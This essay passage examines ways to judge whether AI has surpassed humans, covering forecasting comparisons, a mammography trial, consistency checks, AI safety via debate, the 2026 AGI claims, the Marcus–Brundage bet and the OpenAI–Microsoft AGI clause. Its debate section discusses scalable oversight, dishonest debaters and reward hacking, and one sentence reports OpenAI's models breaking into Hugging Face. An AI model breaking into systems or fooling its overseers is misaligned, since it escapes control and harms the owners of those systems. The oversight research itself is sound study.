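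But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 questions.

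Early leads can also disappear. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking in March, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved.

The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. Together, the two sources suggest that the best AI systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters in late 2026. If AI moves clearly ahead, this method can show it without anyone judging the reasoning behind the forecasts. But the method is slow, and a record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 will be.

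### Cancers found later

Later outcomes can also test medical judgments. Some women with a normal breast screening result are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Doctors call these *interval cancers*. Some grew after the screening, but radiologists missed others that were already there, so fewer interval cancers suggest better readings.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the follow-up results in The Lancet in 2026:

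| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so they don't establish that AI support improved screening. Interval cancers are a better test because they were found without the AI's help. The AI group had 11 fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. AI support greatly reduced the radiologists' workload, and the trial gives good evidence that it did not make screening worse.

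Radiologists made the decisions in both groups, so the study does not show that AI reads scans better than they do. To test that, an AI system would have to make the decisions alone in one group. The same measure could then show whether the AI or the radiologists did better, even if no radiologist could see what the AI had detected.

### Checking answers against each other

When no outcome is available, a judge can still look for contradictions in a system's answers. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that a law will pass by June and a 50% chance that it will pass by December. Any law that passes by June has also passed by December, so the true chance for December can't be lower than the one for June. Whatever the true chances are, at least one of the two answers is wrong by 5 percentage points or more.

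Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, such as mirror images. They could tell that the program had made a mistake without knowing which side was winning. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. In another test, a model granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

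These checks work however far ahead of the judge the system is, but they only detect mistakes. A chess program that rated every position equal would pass every mirror test and still play terribly. A system can also be consistently wrong, for example by overestimating every new law's chance of passing by the same factor.

An inconsistency also does not show that a system is worse than people, who contradict themselves too. A tester could run the same checks on people and compare the rates of inconsistency. A lower rate for the system would show that it was more consistent, but not that it was more often right.

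### Debate between two systems

A weaker judge can also use contradictions between two systems. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that each system would expose the other's mistakes, and that it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

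A chess problem shows why this could help a much weaker judge. Suppose two systems disagree about whether White can force checkmate within five moves. With about 30 legal moves a turn, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of ten half-moves, too many for the judge to examine. But the system that says yes can play White against the other. If both play perfectly, the judge only has to see whether the game ends in checkmate within five moves.

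Irving and colleagues framed this argument in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a single adviser's proof for any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which experts believe is a much larger class and which includes many questions about games. But real systems may not debate perfectly, and people may make mistakes when judging. A dishonest debater might also offer an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't find the flaw.

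In the original experiment, the judge was a small program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, but the judges could not read them. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. However, the judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they lacked the text, not because they were less able than the debaters.

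Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic problems the same year. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when judges had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. On a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings. Debate made no clear difference in the other two.

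Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the debater could solve 62.5%. The gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat this explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

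They also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that longer debates help when they are used to train a model. Letting the first debater reply raised a weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without the reply. The two results are compatible, because a model in training has many chances to learn how to fool the judge, which may make a reply more valuable.

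*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate also helped people. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief.

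The final 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Weighted votes by groups of judges did better, at 65.3%. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance.

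In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how likely oversight was to succeed as the gap between judge and system grew. When the system was 400 Elo points stronger, they estimated a success rate of about 52% for debate and below 14% for three other methods. Their estimates were lower still for stronger systems.

All these researchers could measure accuracy because they already knew the right answers. With a system whose answers nobody could check, they would not know whether the debate had led the judge to the right answer. Debate can expose mistakes a judge would have missed, but by itself it can't show that a system is better than people.

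### Testing the judge

To show superiority, a method has to score people and the system on the same tasks with a measure that stays valid above the human level. Forecasts, medical outcomes and games can provide such a measure, and a proof checker can confirm a result that people had failed to reach. A weaker judge's grades can provide one only if the judge's mistakes don't favour either the people or the system.

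The chess studies suggest testing for such favouritism by repeating the comparison with judges of different strengths. Suppose students, doctors in training and experienced specialists all grade diagnoses by an AI system and by a group of leading doctors. If the AI's lead grows with the judges' expertise, a judge better than any of them would probably also rank the AI higher. If the lead shrinks, the AI may just be better at persuading people who know less.

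This test can still fail if all the judges learned the same mistaken belief from the same textbooks. Following some of the patients to see whose diagnoses proved correct would help reveal such a mistake, and would show how far to trust the grades for the rest.

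## Expert verdicts, bets and contracts

Another way to tell whether AI has surpassed human intelligence is to ask AI experts. In September 2026, several publicly answered a related question, whether AGI had arrived. They disagreed, and those who said it had arrived did not define AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in an interview recorded before the release, where he said he thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere between the previous model and the one after Astra (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He also called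 AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The standard under discussion then was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. If AGI had already arrived by March, it did not arrive with Astra, unless Huang had changed the definition.

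Both men have a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that run it. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he agreed AGI was a marketing term, but that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

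Brockman's stake in the claim doesn't make it false, and he had seen models that outsiders had not. But the same announcement from Walsh would be much stronger evidence, because he would be reversing his public position. Investors seemed indifferent to Huang's claim, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). They may have disbelieved him, or expected the news and bought their shares earlier.

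Walsh also said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. By November HumanSightBench had found many, especially in counting. Walsh was therefore right that Astra does not match every human ability, but a definition that requires success on only "most" tasks allows such failures.

### One system or several

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game and the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In others, a machine must hold an ordinary job or make scientific discoveries by itself.

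Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on a test of using computers and 41.4% on a test of business workflows. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. The comparison for the imitation game relied on results from earlier GPT models.

AGI Society warned against adding up results in this way. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but an internal model more capable than Astra had found it. Astra only wrote and checked the formal version. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have discovered it.

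The mistake is easy to make when AI systems set new records every month. Suppose one system passes four of the ten tests on a list, a second passes three others and a third passes the remaining three. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had passed all ten, although no system had passed more than four. The human expert score on Humanity's Last Exam is the same kind of composite.

A collection of systems is enough for some purposes. For example, a company can send its legal work to one model and its drawings to another. If a program chose the right model for each task and combined the results, the whole could reasonably count as one system. But someone would have to build and test it, because a job that needs both law and drawing may fail when the two parts are put together.

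### The case that AI has already reached human level

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that no individual can do everything, so it is unfair to demand perfection or universal mastery from a machine.

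Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in the University of California's account. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. They say leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that nobody demands the highest before calling a person intelligent.

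They reject several other requirements. They think a mind can be intelligent without moving a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They would also consider an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly but never did anything without being asked. They treat slow learning as a difference in efficiency, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is as good as one who took a year. Chollet's definition, discussed earlier, would count this as a difference in intelligence.

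Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good benchmark results do not establish the flexibility and reliability that AGI originally meant. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, so a test that recorded only verdicts would not have shown how they differed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently.

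They also reply that models struggle with long tasks, and they discount AI proofs of open problems as quick recombinations of known techniques. Those points had weakened by November, after the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes breakdown. The argument about reliability has held up better, as the repeated trials in Humanity's First Exam showed.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the definition in the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers. We credit people with intelligence partly because we know they have brains like ours, so he thinks it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a computer.

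Engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next token. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that this explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that it understands. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not explain. That standard seems too demanding, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained everything they say by the activity of their neurons.

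Maudlin's table is a better objection, but it has less force against open problems, because somebody has to fill in the table and nobody could have entered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before finding one. How a machine works also matters less when the question is whether it has surpassed people. A machine that did every intellectual task better than people would have surpassed them at those tasks, even if philosophers decided that "intelligence" was the wrong word for how it did so.

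The philosopher Daniel Story raises a third objection, that the comment's definition shifts. It is first based on the tasks humans can do, but the comment then calls it "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Tech Policy Press would rather describe clearly what the machines do. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, they show only that AI matches an individual person, which is a lower standard than surpassing the best specialists or humanity as a whole.

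### Whether the standards keep moving

Supporters of AI often complain that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Gary Marcus, who had accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult. Forrester objects that after Astra's release Marcus pointed instead to a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

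Marcus agreed to the ten tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared and almost two years before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But anyone who has endorsed two standards can choose the stricter one when a machine gets close to meeting the other. His critics can likewise choose the easier one, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse AGI's supporters of weakening the definition until existing models meet it.

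Raising a standard can also be reasonable, because a test may turn out to be easier than people thought. In the 2010s the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to work out what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of them right, though they still made elementary mistakes elsewhere.

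Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a limited system passes)

Suppose you give a system a 10% chance of having general ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. If 90% of general systems would pass a test and only 5% of limited ones would, a pass multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability to 67%. If you then learn that 60% of limited systems can pass, the same result multiplies the original odds by only 1.5 and the probability is 14%, even though your definition of general ability hasn't changed.

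Someone who would never accept any result can also use this excuse. A critic who revises a standard fairly should be able to name something the system could not do even though it passed the test, and should set the next standard before seeing the next system. ARC Prize did the latter when it said in advance that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

Some standards of fifty years ago were no lower than today's. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Today's models are much better at reading Shakespeare than at physical tasks such as greasing a car.

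### Ten tasks with a deadline

A bet makes it harder to change the standard afterwards. Marcus (2022) offered to bet $100,000 against Elon Musk's expectations for AGI, and would have conceded if AI succeeded at three of five tasks. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, settled on ten tasks. They agreed that success at eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics.

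The tasks fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies, and learn almost any new video game within hours
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published proofs into a form a computer can check

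A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still have to do two from the last group. This supports Forrester's complaint, since few people could do even one of those. But the bet allows two complete failures, so one persistent weakness could not decide it.

Marcus and Brundage also agreed that ten completely separate systems would not count, but that people may adapt a system to each task within reason, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result, which may take months. At odds of 10 to 1, Brundage needed to be more than 91% confident for the terms to favour him. Both will donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only determines who chooses the charities.

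*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a September 2026 post in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Whether he is right depends on how strictly the judges read the tasks. Astra mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, but those are very simple, and the bet requires "almost any" video game. Claude wrote a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the bet requires converting 20 existing papers without failure. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a great discovery with little human involvement, but its computing cost more than the bet's example of a modest budget.

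### Questions that someone must resolve

Forecasting websites use written *resolution rules*, which state what will count as a yes. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns a bet that at most one milestone from a list would occur by the end of 2025. The list includes a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a Tesla that drives 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake. Any two milestones would decide the bet, so success in mathematics and programming could be enough, even if AI failed the dishwasher test.

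A well-known Metaculus question about the first general AI system requires one unified system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, solve programming problems and answer exam questions with a high average score and a minimum score in every subject. A system that falls short on any one of these requirements does not qualify. Such rules are precise, but they can become outdated, because an exam that seemed demanding when someone wrote the question may be easy a few years later.

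Vague predictions are harder to score. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* rated this mostly false, and added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. It evaluated the programmer Victor Taelin's prediction more easily because his definition of AGI covered only one ability, proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Taelin expected AGI by the end of 2025. That was also false, but the Riemann proof suggests that AI met his standard within the following year.

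### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once gave the question large financial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. According to press reports in December 2024, a 2023 agreement between the companies instead based the test on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

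Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, and using it avoids having to decide how much each ability should count. But a company could earn that much from a popular assistant that is worse than its users at many things, and a far more capable system might earn less if competitors offered something similar.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. If the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so a neutral panel made sense. The announcement did not name the experts or say how they should treat a system that was excellent at some work and poor at the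 rest.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process had not changed. In April Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and the announcement does not mention a panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The payments therefore no longer depended on whether Brockman was right when he made his claim in September.

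The attempts differ both in how they treat uneven abilities and in who gives the verdict:

| Attempt | Uneven abilities | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Two failures in ten allowed | Judges both men accept |
| Manifold question | Any two milestones are enough | Manifold |
| Metaculus question | Every part required of one system | Metaculus |
| October 2025 contract | Left to the experts | Independent panel |

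A panel can consider evidence nobody foresaw, such as a system's dependence on a particular harness. Fixed rules give the judges less room to favour one side. Marcus and Brundage combined the two, which seems the best of these designs, although their list covers little ordinary paid work and no physical skills.

### Whether any event would produce agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make people agree that AGI was close. He began with a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works partly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else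 has heard it.

He didn't expect anything to play this role for AI. He thought experts would keep saying that AGI was decades away, and that each impressive result would leave room for someone to explain why it didn't count. At a conference, he had asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas. A few months later, AI scores on them showed a large and unexpected improvement, but were still below 80%.

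Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often act on serious dangers without any such event. Concern about climate change, for example, grew as evidence accumulated and more people spoke about it. On this view, the lack of one decisive signal matters less, because many weaker signals can gradually change what people believe and feel able to say.

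The events of 2026 support what Yudkowsky said about agreement. Yates and Marcus disagreed even about what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, though people had named it in advance as a warning sign. But people acted without agreeing. Fried reports that worries about the pace of AI grew louder after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also delayed Astra for more safety testing because its hacking ability might reach a threshold the company had set beforehand, and it could do so without anyone deciding whether Astra was an AGI.

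People also forecast the progress poorly. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Some forecasts were too high. Epoch AI found that forecasters had expected about 90% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 80%.

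People can forecast badly and still recognise what has happened, since everyone could accept the 94% once the results came out. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, similarly found that the company's staff and the US public largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do later. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know more about the technology, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on it.

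In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone, when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Including every occupation makes those dates later, because AI doesn't reach the milestone until it succeeds in the last one. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and Todd's results suggest that forecasters like these tend to predict dates that are too late. Someone could accept 2050 for this milestone and still think that AI overtook people in mathematics in 2026.
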